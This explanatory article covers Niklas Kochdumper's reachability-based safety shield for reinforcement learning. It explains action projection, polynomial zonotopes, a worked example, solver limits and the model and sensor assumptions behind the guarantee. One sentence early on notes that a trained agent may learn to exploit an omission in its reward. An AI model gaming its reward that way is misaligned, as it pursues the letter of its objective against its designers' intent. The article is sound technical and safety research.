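# Niklas Kochdumper's work on provably safe reinforcement learning by action projection and reachability analysis

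## The problem and Kochdumper's approach to it

Niklas Kochdumper is Professor of Spacecraft Control at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). His field is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a machine such as a car or a drone cannot enter a dangerous state. With Hanna Krasowski, Xiao Wang, Stanley Bak and Matthias Althoff, he developed a way to make a controller trained by machine learning safe without proving anything about the controller itself. A separate program checks each action the controller proposes and, if it cannot prove the action safe, substitutes the nearest one it has proved safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes the method and was published in the *IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems* in 2023.

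Kochdumper earned his doctorate at TUM under Althoff in 2022, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*. Much of his work since then concerns reachability analysis, which computes all states a system could be in at a given time under any permitted disturbance. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Bak's group at Stony Brook University from 2021 to 2023, then moved to Eugene Asarin's group in Paris, and became a junior professor at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in March 2025. His Munich professorship began on 1 March 2026, according to his TUM interview, though the university's profile page gives February.

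### Why training gives no hard guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of the system, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that is usually a neural network and is learned rather than written by hand. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. An untrained agent explores largely at random, so it takes many bad actions before it learns to avoid them, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous on a road.

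Subtracting reward for every violation of a safety rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow the rule. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points and a shortcut past an obstacle ends in a collision once in a thousand attempts. The shortcut's average penalty is 0.1 points, so an agent that maximises its average reward will take it if the time saved is worth 0.2 points. A larger penalty changes this calculation but does not remove the other difficulties that *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), describes. A designer may overlook a detail when writing the reward, and the agent may then learn to exploit the omission. Even with a correct reward, agents struggle in states unlike those they met in training. An agent may also learn to act safely but ignore its task.

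In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the reward subject to explicit safety constraints. It still learns those constraints from experience, which it can only gain by violating them. With enough training it usually learns a safer policy, but there is no proof that its next action will be safe. Probabilistic methods, which estimate how likely an action is to be safe, occasionally allow an unsafe one. Kochdumper and colleagues accept these methods for uses where a mistake does little damage, and note that constrained learning has the advantage of needing no model of the system. They reserve the term "provably safe reinforcement learning" for methods with a hard guarantee, which do need a model.

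### The task and the shield

The method addresses what control engineers call a reach-avoid task. A differential equation describes the motion of the system:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state (for a car, its position, speed and orientation), u is the control input, or the agent's action, and w is a disturbance that stays within known bounds. The input also has physical limits; a steering wheel, for example, turns only so far. The controller must bring the state into a goal set 𝒢 without ever letting it enter any of the unsafe sets ℱ₁, …, ℱₒ, which may move, as other cars do.

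The agent can learn to reach the goal, but it must not enter an unsafe set even once. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore add a safety shield, a program between the agent and the machine that checks each proposed action and corrects it if necessary. Other authors call the shield a safety filter or, in aerospace, run time assurance. Oh and Nguyen (2026) define a safety filter as a monitor that overrides unsafe candidate actions, so that the agent can explore and learn inside a safe region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this approach with changing the reward, which does not guarantee safety in operation. Because the shield checks only the proposed action, it works with any untrusted controller, learned or not.

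### Masking, replacement and projection

How should a shield deal with an unsafe action? Suppose a small car is approaching an obstacle. It can steer between −0.3 and 0.3 radians, but every angle between −0.1 and 0.2 leads to a crash. Without the shield, the agent would choose 0.1.

*Action masking* removes the unsafe angles before the agent chooses. This is easy with a short list of separate actions, because the program can check each one, set the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and scale up the rest. If an agent gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. With continuous actions, the program needs an explicit description of the whole safe set, which often has a complicated shape. Even in the car example, it consists of two separate pieces. Krasowski and colleagues give a formula for continuous masking, but it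 requires the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full set of actions.

*Action replacement* lets the agent choose an action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. The substitute may come from a failsafe controller that brakes, a human supervisor or a random draw among the safe angles, and it may be unrelated to the agent's choice. A random draw might give −0.25, which sends the car round the wrong side of the obstacle, and enough such corrections can keep the agent from ever finishing its task.

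*Action projection* solves an optimisation problem to find the provably safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, in this case 0.2. Kochdumper and colleagues chose this method because a small correction preserves more of the agent's plan than replacement does. Their argument is plausible for steering and thrust, where nearby actions have similar effects, but this does not hold for every kind of action.

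### Three ways to compute a projection

The difficult part of the optimisation problem is expressing "this action is safe" as constraints that a solver can handle within a fraction of a second.

A *control barrier function* assigns to each state s a number h(s), which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The safety condition limits how fast this number may fall. In the usual form, for a system ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a with action a, it reads

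∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Imagine a cart that rolls towards a wall, with h the distance to the wall in metres and α(h) = h per second. At ten metres the cart may approach at up to 10 metres per second and at one metre at up to 1, so it never hits the wall. The action enters the inequality linearly, and with the ordinary Euclidean distance the projection becomes a quadratic program, a kind of problem that solvers handle quickly.

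Kochdumper and colleagues object that a suitable h is often hard to find, especially when obstacles move, and that its safe region usually excludes many safe states. The quick solution also requires the action to enter the equation of motion linearly, because otherwise the optimisation problem becomes non-convex. Disturbances, measurement errors and input limits are also difficult to handle. For example, the inequality may require harder braking than the brakes can deliver. They concede, however, that in a static environment a valid barrier function guarantees safety for unlimited time, whereas their own basic shield guarantees it only over a finite planning horizon. Extending the guarantee beyond that horizon requires an addition, such as a failsafe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe plan, or a rule that every plan must end with the system at rest in a safe state.

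*Model predictive control* needs no barrier function. At each step, a solver searches for the sequence of future actions that keeps all predicted states out of the unsafe sets and whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal. The machine executes that first action, and the solver plans again. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the sequence must also end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If the solver finds no such sequence at the next step, the machine follows the previous plan until it reaches the terminal set.

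The objection here concerns robustness, because a solver predicts one future for each sequence of actions, while a real system subject to disturbances has infinitely many possible futures. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that, for nonlinear systems, one usually cannot write these uncertainties directly into the optimisation problem. This makes robustness difficult but not impossible to achieve. Krasowski and colleagues refer to robust variants for bounded disturbances and to others that account for measurement error. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* reports a more recent adaptive framework by Hilde Gerold, published in March 2026, for predictive shielding of reinforcement learning under uncertainty. Moving obstacles remain a problem, because they may cause the terminal set to change with time.

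Kochdumper's shield is based on *parameterized reachability analysis*. It computes the set of states that the system could reach from its current state under any permitted action, and keeps track of which action leads to which part of the set. It then finds where this set overlaps an unsafe set, translates the overlap into constraints on the action, and projects the agent's action onto the set of actions that satisfy them. Disturbances and measurement errors enlarge the computed set, so robustness to them requires no separate step. The sets are polynomial zonotopes, which can bend to follow the curved effects of an action on a nonlinear system.

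Kochdumper's approach differs from other uses of reachability analysis because it keeps the link between actions and states. The Hamilton-Jacobi method works backwards from each unsafe set to the states from which the system might enter it. It needs a separate computation for every unsafe set, and it covers the state space with a grid. At 100 points per dimension, two state variables require 10,000 points and ten require 10²⁰. Another approach computes the reachable set for the proposed action alone and pushes that set away from the obstacles, so it must recompute the set after every small correction.

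### The trajectory safeguard of Shao and colleagues

The closest predecessor, *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* by Shao, Chen, Kousik and Vasudevan (2020, revised 2021), also parameterizes the reachable set by the action. Its agent selects the parameters of a short trajectory rather than motor commands, and a low-level controller makes the robot follow that trajectory. For a four-rotor drone, the parameters are the peak velocities in the three spatial directions, with a combined limit of 5 metres per second. The drone follows a smooth curve to reach the chosen velocity after 1.5 seconds, then a second curve that brings it to rest at 3 seconds. Since each plan ends in a stop, the robot always has a manoeuvre to fall back on if the search for the next plan fails.

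The safeguard computes reachable sets for this simplified trajectory model and adds a margin for the real robot's error in tracking the curve. If the agent's choice is unsafe, the safeguard draws random parameters, sorts them by distance from the agent's choice and takes the nearest that satisfies the constraints. Krasowski and colleagues therefore classify the method as replacement, although Kochdumper and colleagues discuss it as a form of projection. Both labels are partly right, because the method finds the closest safe action in the sample but may miss a closer one outside it.

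Kochdumper's shield differs from this design in its model, its approximation and its search. It can work directly on the original nonlinear equations of motion, with no intermediate trajectory model. It approximates those equations by polynomials, which capture more of an action's effect on the path than the linear functions used in the safeguard. It replaces random draws with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles both continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Random search takes little computation and is sufficient for some systems, but when an action has many components, a limited number of draws may miss a small safe region.

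### Shielding a network and verifying one

A shield treats the neural network as a black box and checks its output. Kochdumper has also worked on the alternative of proving properties of the network itself. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) treats two versions of that problem. In open-loop verification, the task is to show that the network on its own gives acceptable outputs for all inputs in a given set, for instance that a little noise does not change how an image classifier labels a picture. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a physical system, and the proof has to cover how the two interact over time.

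In both cases, the difficulty is working out which outputs a whole set of inputs can produce. For a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, the exact set of outputs can have up to 2ᵛ separate pieces, where v is the number of neurons. The 2022 method therefore computes a set that encloses the exact one. Layer by layer, it bounds each neuron's possible inputs, fits a quadratic curve to the neuron's response over that range, applies the curve to the set and adds a bound on the error of the fit. For a ReLU neuron with inputs between −1 and 1, the curve is (x + 1)²/4, which lies between 0 and 0.25 above the true response. The best-known linear enclosure has an error band from −0.25 to 0.25, which is twice as wide.

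A successful closed-loop proof establishes safety before the machine is switched on, so nothing has to be computed while it runs. But the proof holds only for one network and one set of starting states. The engineer has to redo it after retraining the network, and has no safe controller if the proof fails. Verifying a finished network also doesn't protect anything during training, which is why Krasowski and colleagues leave such methods out of their survey. A shield needs no access to the network's weights and can work while they are still changing, but it has to compute a new proof at every step, on board and in time.

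### Kochdumper's current position

Kochdumper explains on his research page that he pursues both lines of work because it is often completely unclear to humans what a neural network has learned. He repeated the point in a 2026 interview with his university, TUM (*Appointment with... Niklas Kochdumper*), and named reinforcement learning with safety guarantees as a central focus of his research in Munich. He said that such learning could save fuel in the collection of space debris, but that the difficulty of knowing what a system has learned is a serious concern in spaceflight, where poor decisions can have grave consequences. His answer is the safety filter, which reviews the system's decisions and corrects any that may be unsafe.

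Spacecraft researchers have begun to test safety filters on reinforcement learning agents. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) adds one to an agent that must turn a spacecraft without pointing it in a forbidden direction, and in simulation the filtered agent obeyed the constraint. Kochdumper's three papers from 2025 on the page *Niklas Kochdumper* in the computer science bibliography dblp are on other topics, namely simplifying zonotopes, reachability for a class of linearized models, and learning models from noisy data.

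In the same interview, he asked researchers to publish their code and scripts with their results, arguing that complex methods are hard for others to retrace and confirm. He said he could imagine conferences making such requirements more binding. The code for the 2022 shield is public, and between 2020 and 2025 he received three repeatability awards from the main conference on hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

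## How the nearest safe action is computed

Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the shield's calculations with a system small enough to check by hand:

ẋ₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w₁
ẋ₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂

The system starts at (0, 0) and runs for one second under a constant action (u₁, u₂), with u₁ between −1 and 0 and u₂ between 0 and 2. The noise w₁ stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The unsafe set consists of all points where both 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8.

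This system is simple enough to integrate directly. Without noise, its position after one second is

x₁(1) = 4 + 1.7u₁ + u₁²u₂
x₂(1) = 1.7 + u₁u₂

If the agent proposes u = (−0.35, 1), the system ends at about (3.53, 1.35). There, 4x₁ + x₂ is 15.46 and x₁ + 4x₂ is 8.93, so the proposal is unsafe. Most nonlinear systems have no formula for the end state, so the shield has to work with sets that enclose the true states.

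### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors g, called generators, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : −1 ≤ αₖ ≤ 1 }

The permitted actions in the example form a rectangle, which is a zonotope with centre (−0.5, 1) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Each action corresponds to one pair of factors, through u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂. The agent's proposal has the factors (0.3, 0). Adding zonotopes and multiplying them by matrices takes little computation, but a zonotope is always convex and symmetric about its centre, so it fits a curved set badly.

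A polynomial zonotope removes this limit by allowing products and powers of the factors. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, define it in a form equivalent to

PZ = { c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α)gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ : −1 ≤ αₖ, βⱼ ≤ 1 }

where each mᵢ(α) is a product of powers of the factors, such as α₁³α₂. For example, the points (α, α²) form a piece of a parabola, which is not convex. The α are called dependent factors, because one of them can appear in several terms and move them all together. Each independent factor β scales a single vector. Kochdumper and Althoff keep both kinds because computations with dependent factors are exact but expensive, while those with independent factors are fast but often enlarge the set. Their sparse format stores only the terms that occur. An earlier format stored every combination up to a chosen degree, which comes to 30,045,015 vectors for twenty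 factors and degree ten.

In the shield, the dependent factors encode the action, and the independent factors encode noise and approximation error.

### One reachable set for all actions

The shield adds the action to the state as extra variables that stay constant (u̇ = 0). The initial set then combines the current state with every permitted action, and the reachability algorithm keeps the factors α₁ and α₂ throughout the computation.

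That algorithm is called conservative polynomialization. It divides the planning horizon into short time steps. In each step, it replaces the equation of motion with a Taylor polynomial and adds a set that contains every error the replacement could cause. The error depends on the region the system crosses during the step, but that region also depends on the error. The algorithm therefore assumes an error set, computes the resulting region, and bounds the error over that region. The assumed set is valid if it contains the bound; otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the set and repeats the calculation.

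For the example, the paper gives this reachable set after one second:

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β₁
x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂

The exact solution differs only slightly, with 0.35 and −0.5 in place of 0.34 and −0.49, and an uncertainty of 0.01 in place of 0.1.

The α in these formulas are the same numbers that describe the action, a property called dependency preservation. Inserting (0.3, 0) therefore gives the small slice of the reachable set that belongs to the agent's proposed action. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff proved in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (2019) that such a slice always contains every true state that can follow from the chosen starting values. They showed that the algorithm's operations preserve the link between a starting value and its slice, even when applied one after another.

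Many other ways of describing sets break that link. For example, each number in the interval from −1 to 3 can be described as a mixture of the two endpoints, so that 2 is one quarter of −1 plus three quarters of 3. The function 2x² maps the interval to the range from 0 to 18. The same mixture of the new endpoints is 13.5, but the correct value is 2 · 2² = 8. As a polynomial zonotope, the interval is 1 + 2α, and the number 2 has α = 0.5. Applying the function gives 2 + 8α + 8α², which is 8 at α = 0.5.

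### From obstacles to inequalities

The shield represents each obstacle as a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face gives one inequality, and a point is outside the obstacle if it violates at least one of them. In the example, a final state is therefore safe if 4x₁ + x₂ < 14 *or* x₁ + 4x₂ < 8.

Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper translates this condition into a condition on the factors. Write the obstacle as the set of points with aₗ · x ≤ bₗ for every face l. Fixing the action leaves a small zonotope with a centre p(α), which depends on the action, and generators hⱼ, which represent the uncertainty. The action is safe if at least one face satisfies

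aₗ · p(α) − Σⱼ |aₗ · hⱼ| > bₗ

The sum is the largest displacement toward the obstacle that noise and approximation error can cause, since each βⱼ may take whichever sign brings the state closer. If the inequality holds, the entire slice lies beyond that face. The true state lies in the slice because dependencies are preserved, so it cannot be in the obstacle. Geometrically, this is equivalent to pushing each face of the obstacle outwards by that displacement and treating the slice as a single point.

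For the face x₁ + 4x₂ = 8 of the example, inserting the reachable set gives

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

and for the face 4x₁ + x₂ = 14 it gives

1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 1.46α₁α₂ + α₁² + α₁²α₂ ≤ −1.2

The shield repeats this for every time interval in the planning horizon and every obstacle. It needs constraints only where a reachable set and an obstacle overlap. To find these pairs, it encloses the polynomial zonotope in ordinary zonotopes and splits it into smaller pieces until it can prove or rule out an intersection. An action is safe over the whole horizon if it satisfies at least one inequality for each overlapping pair. For a robot with a body, the shield replaces the reachable states with all the points the body could occupy.

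### Finding the nearest safe action

The remaining task in the example is to minimise (α₁ − 0.3)² + α₂² while satisfying at least one of the two inequalities. Standard solvers expect a list of constraints that must all hold, and have no direct way to express "at least one". Kochdumper and colleagues therefore give each face a binary variable λ, which is 0 or 1. The variables of one overlapping pair must add up to 1, and the solver enforces an inequality only if its λ is 1. (The general formula in the paper has the wrong sign on the right-hand side of the inequality, but the worked example has the right one.)

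The better face is the one whose safe side contains factors closer to the proposal. On the safe side of 4x₁ + x₂ = 14, the closest factors are about (−0.42, −0.46), at a distance of 0.86. On the safe side of x₁ + 4x₂ = 8, they are about (0.01, 0.19), at a distance of 0.34, so the second face is the better choice. A computer can try both faces here, but twenty overlapping pairs with four faces each give 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. Solvers avoid trying them all by discarding groups of combinations that cannot improve on the best answer so far.

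The shield measures "nearest" by the distance between factors. In the example, one unit of α₁ is half a unit of u₁, while one unit of α₂ is a full unit of u₂, so a change in u₁ counts twice as heavily as an equal change in u₂. The factors (0.01, 0.19) correspond to the action (−0.49, 1.19). If the shield measured distance in the action's own units, it would choose about (−0.54, 1.07). Scaling each component by its range makes sense when one is a speed and another an angle, but it is a design choice that affects which action counts as the smallest correction.

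### An inconsistency in the published example

Kochdumper and colleagues give the answer as (0.04, 0.2), or u = (−0.48, 1.2). In the exact solution, this action takes the system to about (3.46, 1.12), where x₁ + 4x₂ is 7.96. Noise can add at most 0.01 to this sum, so the final state is safe. The earlier states are also safe because x₁ + 4x₂ increases throughout that second.

However, the printed answer violates the printed constraint, because it makes the left-hand side −0.24, which is above the limit of −0.3. That limit uses an uncertainty of 0.1 in x₁, but noise of at most 0.01 over one second can shift x₁ by only 0.01. With an uncertainty of 0.01, the limit would be −0.21, and the printed answer would satisfy the constraint.

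The value 0.1 may be correct, because the independent term must also cover approximation error, and the slightly shifted coefficients suggest that there was some. The nearest safe point is about (0.01, 0.19) if the uncertainty is 0.1, and about (0.03, 0.17) if it is 0.01, so the printed answer is not quite right in either case. This does not affect Theorem 1, but a new implementation tested on the example should give a different result from the printed one.

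### Whether the solver finds the smallest correction

Whether mixed-integer optimisation finds the smallest correction depends on the solver, although Kochdumper and colleagues write that it "always finds the action with the smallest correction". They use the commercial solver Gurobi for linear and quadratic versions of the problem, and the open-source solver BONMIN for the full version with polynomial constraints. COIN-OR, which distributes BONMIN, states in the manual that its methods are exact for convex functions and only heuristics otherwise, and that BONMIN "is not a global optimizer". The polynomial constraints are generally not convex, so BONMIN may return an action that is better than its immediate neighbours even though a much smaller correction exists elsewhere.

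For such problems, COIN-OR's *Setting Options* lists options for restarting from several random points, which it describes as very experimental. Belotti, Kirches and colleagues discuss alternatives such as spatial branch-and-bound, which divides the search region into pieces and computes a bound for each. This can establish a global optimum, but it usually takes longer.

The claim about the smallest correction is therefore too strong for the full problem. The safety guarantee does not depend on it, because Theorem 1 applies to every action that satisfies the constraints, whether or not it is the nearest. A poor local solution reduces performance, as does failing to find a safe action when one exists. The continuous solver inside BONMIN relaxes all bounds by a factor of 10⁻⁸ by default, so a careful implementation would add a small margin to each constraint.

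The problem disappears when the safe region is convex, because any local minimum of the distance is then also the global minimum. The safe region was convex in the one experiment that solved the full polynomial problem, which involved a drone moving in two dimensions. Convexity also guarantees a single nearest safe action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) assume a convex safe set for this reason. They call the assumption mild because engineers commonly use convex approximations that lie inside the true safe set.

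Kochdumper and colleagues mention the same simplification as an option, because a convex region needs no binary variables. It can change the result considerably. In the earlier steering example, the larger of the two safe pieces runs from −0.3 to −0.1 radians. A shield restricted to that piece would replace the proposed angle of 0.1 with −0.1 instead of 0.2, and send the car around the other side of the obstacle.

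### Actions that change over time

Holding one action constant for the whole planning horizon is very restrictive. For example, a car that must swerve and then straighten might have no safe constant steering angle. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore allow the shield to plan with more flexible control laws, provided the agent uses the same kind.

A *piecewise constant* law divides the horizon into segments and applies a separate constant action in each. The shield computes the reachable set for the first segment, combines it with the full set of permitted actions, and uses the result to start the next segment. With two segments and a two-part action, there are four factors to optimise. In the running example, just two segments produce a larger reachable set than an action that varies quadratically with time, which improves the chance of finding a safe plan. But the quadratic law changes more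 smoothly, which is easier on passengers and machinery.

A *feedback* law reacts to disturbances while the plan is running:

u = u_ref + K(x − x_ref)

Here u_ref is the planned action, x_ref is the path the system would follow without disturbances, and K is a fixed matrix that determines how strongly the controller corrects deviations. Suppose a vehicle moves according to ẋ = u + w, where the noise w is at most 0.1 metres per second. Under a fixed plan, the noise could push the vehicle one metre off course in ten seconds. If the controller subtracts the current deviation from the planned speed (K = −1 per second), a deviation of 0.1 metres produces a correction that cancels the strongest noise, so the vehicle stays within 0.1 metres of x_ref. This keeps the reachable set narrow, so the shield can approve more plans. However, every plan must leave part of the input range free for corrections.

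With any of these laws, the shield plans for the full horizon but carries out only the first part before planning again. This lets it respond to moving obstacles and makes it less likely to reach a dead end.

### Making the computation fast enough

The running time of the reachability algorithm grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables n, so doubling n multiplies it by about 32. Mixed-integer optimisation is NP-hard in general, which means no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Many practical instances are far easier than the worst case. Kochdumper and colleagues offer three shortcuts that reduce the computation further, but each can make the shield reject more safe actions.

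To make the constraints linear, the shield can enclose each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one. It keeps the terms that are linear in the action factors and replaces every product or power with a new independent factor. For example, α₁² lies between 0 and 1, so it becomes 0.5 + 0.5β. If the shield also measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes, the task becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which solvers handle much faster. Every action that satisfies the linear constraints also satisfies the original ones, so the guarantee still holds.

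Kochdumper and colleagues describe the resulting action as close to optimal, but this depends on how strongly the reachable set curves. In the running example, the face x₁ + 4x₂ = 8 now gives 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31, and no action satisfies the constraint for the other face. The nearest safe factors are about (−0.99, 0). With the polynomial constraints and the same measure of distance, they would be about (−0.13, 0). The shield would move u₁ from −0.35 to −0.99, although −0.57 is enough. The example is an unfavourable case because its actions span a wide and strongly curved set. The shield can avoid some unnecessary corrections by testing the agent's proposal against the original constraints first and using the linear ones only if the proposal fails.

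**Constraint grouping.** Consecutive reachable sets often overlap the same obstacle and produce nearly identical constraints. The paper gives the pair

1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3
1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3

The shield replaces both by one constraint with the average coefficients, 1.2 and 0.6. Each original coefficient differs from the average by 0.1, and neither α₁ nor α₁α₂ can exceed 1 in size, so the left-hand side can be wrong by at most 0.2. Subtracting this from the limit gives

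1.2α₁ + 0.6α₁α₂ ≤ 0.1

Any action that satisfies the grouped constraint also satisfies both original constraints. The grouped constraint is more restrictive, however. At α₂ = 0, it allows α₁ only up to 0.08, while the originals allow it up to 0.23. Grouping reduces the number of binary variables and therefore the number of combinations the solver may have to consider.

Engineers can do most of the reachability analysis before the machine starts. They compute the reachable set for a whole region of starting states, encoding both the starting state and the action in dependent factors. During operation, the shield inserts the factors of the current state to obtain the matching slice of that set. This takes on the order of n² operations instead of n⁵.

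A large starting region makes the enclosure less accurate, so engineers divide the state space into smaller regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Symmetry reduces this number. A car responds to its controls in the same way at every position and orientation, so engineers can shift and rotate one set to cover them all. Kochdumper and colleagues needed 5 sets for a model racecar with five state variables, but 256 for the two-dimensional drone, which has six.

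## What is guaranteed, and on which assumptions

The shield's guarantee is a statement about the equation of motion. For an approved action u, Kochdumper and colleagues prove that

ξ(t, x₀, u, w) ∉ ℱᵢ(t)

where ξ is the state that the equation predicts at time t. This holds for every time up to the end of the planning horizon and for every listed unsafe set ℱᵢ. It also holds for all process noise w within the set W, and for every true starting state x₀ that differs from the measured one by an error within the set V. In other words, no permitted disturbance takes the modelled system into a listed unsafe set before the horizon ends.

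The shield accounts for measurement error by starting its reachability analysis from all states compatible with the measurement. It represents the error with independent factors because it can control the action but not the error.

In a reach-avoid task, the guarantee covers only avoiding unsafe states, so a car that stays parked may satisfy it forever without reaching its goal. Whether the guarantee holds on a real machine depends on the model, the sensors, the computing time, whether a safe action exists at every step, and whether the formulas and code are correct.

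### The model must cover the real machine

Kochdumper writes on his research page that a real system always behaves slightly differently from even the most accurate model. He calls this a huge problem for formal verification, which aims to verify the real system. His solution is to add uncertainty to the model until it explains all measurements of the real system. Engineers call such a model conformant.

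*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as reachset conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's reachable set at every time step and in every possible test case. Safety then carries over from the model to the real system, because an obstacle that does not touch the model's reachable set cannot touch the real system's set inside it. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same reasoning to reduce safety over a finite horizon to checking that two sets do not overlap.

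Kochdumper and colleagues obtained their bounds for the F1tenth car, a model racecar about half a metre long, by conformance checking on recorded runs. A check of this kind computes the model's reachable set for the commands in each run and tests whether every measurement lies inside. If one lies outside, the engineer has to enlarge the bounds. For the racecar, the process noise came to at most 0.007 m/s² in acceleration and 0.0132 radians per second in turning. The measurement error reached about 6 centimetres in position and 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, in orientation. (The paper prints the position error in metres per second, but it must be a length.)

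In the racecar's model, Kochdumper and colleagues call the second input u₂ a steering angle, but their equation for the orientation ψ is ψ̇ = u₂ + w₂, which makes the car turn at the rate u₂ whatever its speed. A real car does not rotate while standing still, even with its wheels turned. The small bound on w₂ suggests that u₂ was a turning rate, which other software on the car converted into a steering angle. If u₂ was the steering angle, the model would be wrong at low speed, and the error could have shown up in the recorded runs only if they included slow turns.

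No finite set of runs can rule out behaviour that has not yet occurred. Suppose an engineer records the largest deviation in each of 99 independent runs under identical conditions and uses the maximum as the bound. The chance that the next run exceeds it is 1 in 100, because each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest deviation. Worn tyres or a wet floor can make the chance much higher. Kochdumper and colleagues do not report how many runs they recorded or under what conditions.

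*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges this limit, since it has to approximate the real reachable set with measurements. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) lists newer methods that use scenario theory, a statistical theory of decisions based on samples, to bound the probability that unseen data will violate the model. These methods make the limit measurable but do not remove it. The shield's guarantee is therefore absolute only if the bounds W and V hold, and the evidence for those bounds is statistical. This weakens the sharp distinction Kochdumper and colleagues draw between their method and probabilistic ones, although the shield still has the advantage of covering every combination of disturbances within the bounds, including the worst.

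Conformance also depends on the algorithm used to compute the sets. If the check used a loose algorithm, a measurement may lie inside the computed set but outside the model's true reachable set. A tighter algorithm could then exclude, during verification, behaviour that the real machine has already shown. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires verification to use the same algorithm as the check, or a more over-approximative one. Kochdumper and colleagues used the AROC toolbox for conformance checking and the CORA toolbox for the shield's reachable sets, and do not discuss whether this condition holds.

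Krasowski and colleagues write in their survey that provably safe reinforcement learning is "not applicable" without a conformant model. They describe two lines of work that relax this requirement. Selim and colleagues developed black-box reachability analysis for systems with unknown dynamics. Fulton and Platzer use a model monitor, a program that compares the running system's recent behaviour with the model. In a later version, the engineer supplies several models, and the guarantee holds if at least one of them is correct at all times. However, a monitor can detect a wrong model only after the machine has departed from it, which may be too late to avoid a collision.

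### The state and the obstacles must be known within bounds

The racecar detects obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The shield encloses all measured points in polytopes and treats the polytopes as the unsafe sets. If a surface returns no usable reflection, as can happen with glass, it produces no points and the shield does not treat it as unsafe.

The car's internal sensors measure its speed, but a particle filter estimates its position and orientation. The filter maintains many guesses about where the car is and gives more weight to those that best fit the lidar measurements. This usually works well, but when two parts of a building look alike, the filter can choose the wrong one. Its error may then be metres, while the shield allows for 6 centimetres. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a provably safe system also needs a perception module verified to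 produce observations that are correct within the noise bounds. The racecar's bounds are based on recorded data, and Kochdumper and colleagues do not prove that the particle filter stays within them.

The feedback law has a smaller gap. The published formula uses the true state, but a real controller has only a measurement, so an implementer would have to include the error of every later measurement as a further disturbance. Among the experiments, only the simulated driving uses this law.

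The future movements of other vehicles are unknown, so for the driving experiment Kochdumper and colleagues used SPOT, which computes all the places other road users could occupy if they obey the traffic rules. The guarantee therefore does not cover a driver who runs a red light. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken safety in this way to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a violation.

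Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, describes a related method for urban intersections that drops the assumption of lawful behaviour and ignores right-of-way rules. The car caused no collisions, but it reached its goal much less often, mainly because it waited until the intersection was certain to be free. Assuming lawful behaviour is therefore a reasonable compromise for ordinary traffic, provided nobody presents the result as a guarantee against all collisions.

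### A safe action must exist at every step

An action can be safe for the whole planning horizon and still lead to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The driving experiment uses a horizon of 0.8 seconds and replans every 0.4 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 24 metres in 0.8 seconds, but braking at 8 m/s², it needs 3.75 seconds and 56 metres to stop.

Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the road 40 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve. The shield lets the car keep its speed because the car cannot reach the obstacle within 0.8 seconds. At the next planning step the obstacle is 28 metres away, and the shield allows the same speed again. One step later it is 16 metres away. Even under full braking the car would travel 21 metres in the next 0.8 seconds, so no safe action is left. Each of the shield's proofs was correct but covered only 0.8 seconds, and the car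 needed to start braking at least 56 metres from the obstacle to stop in time.

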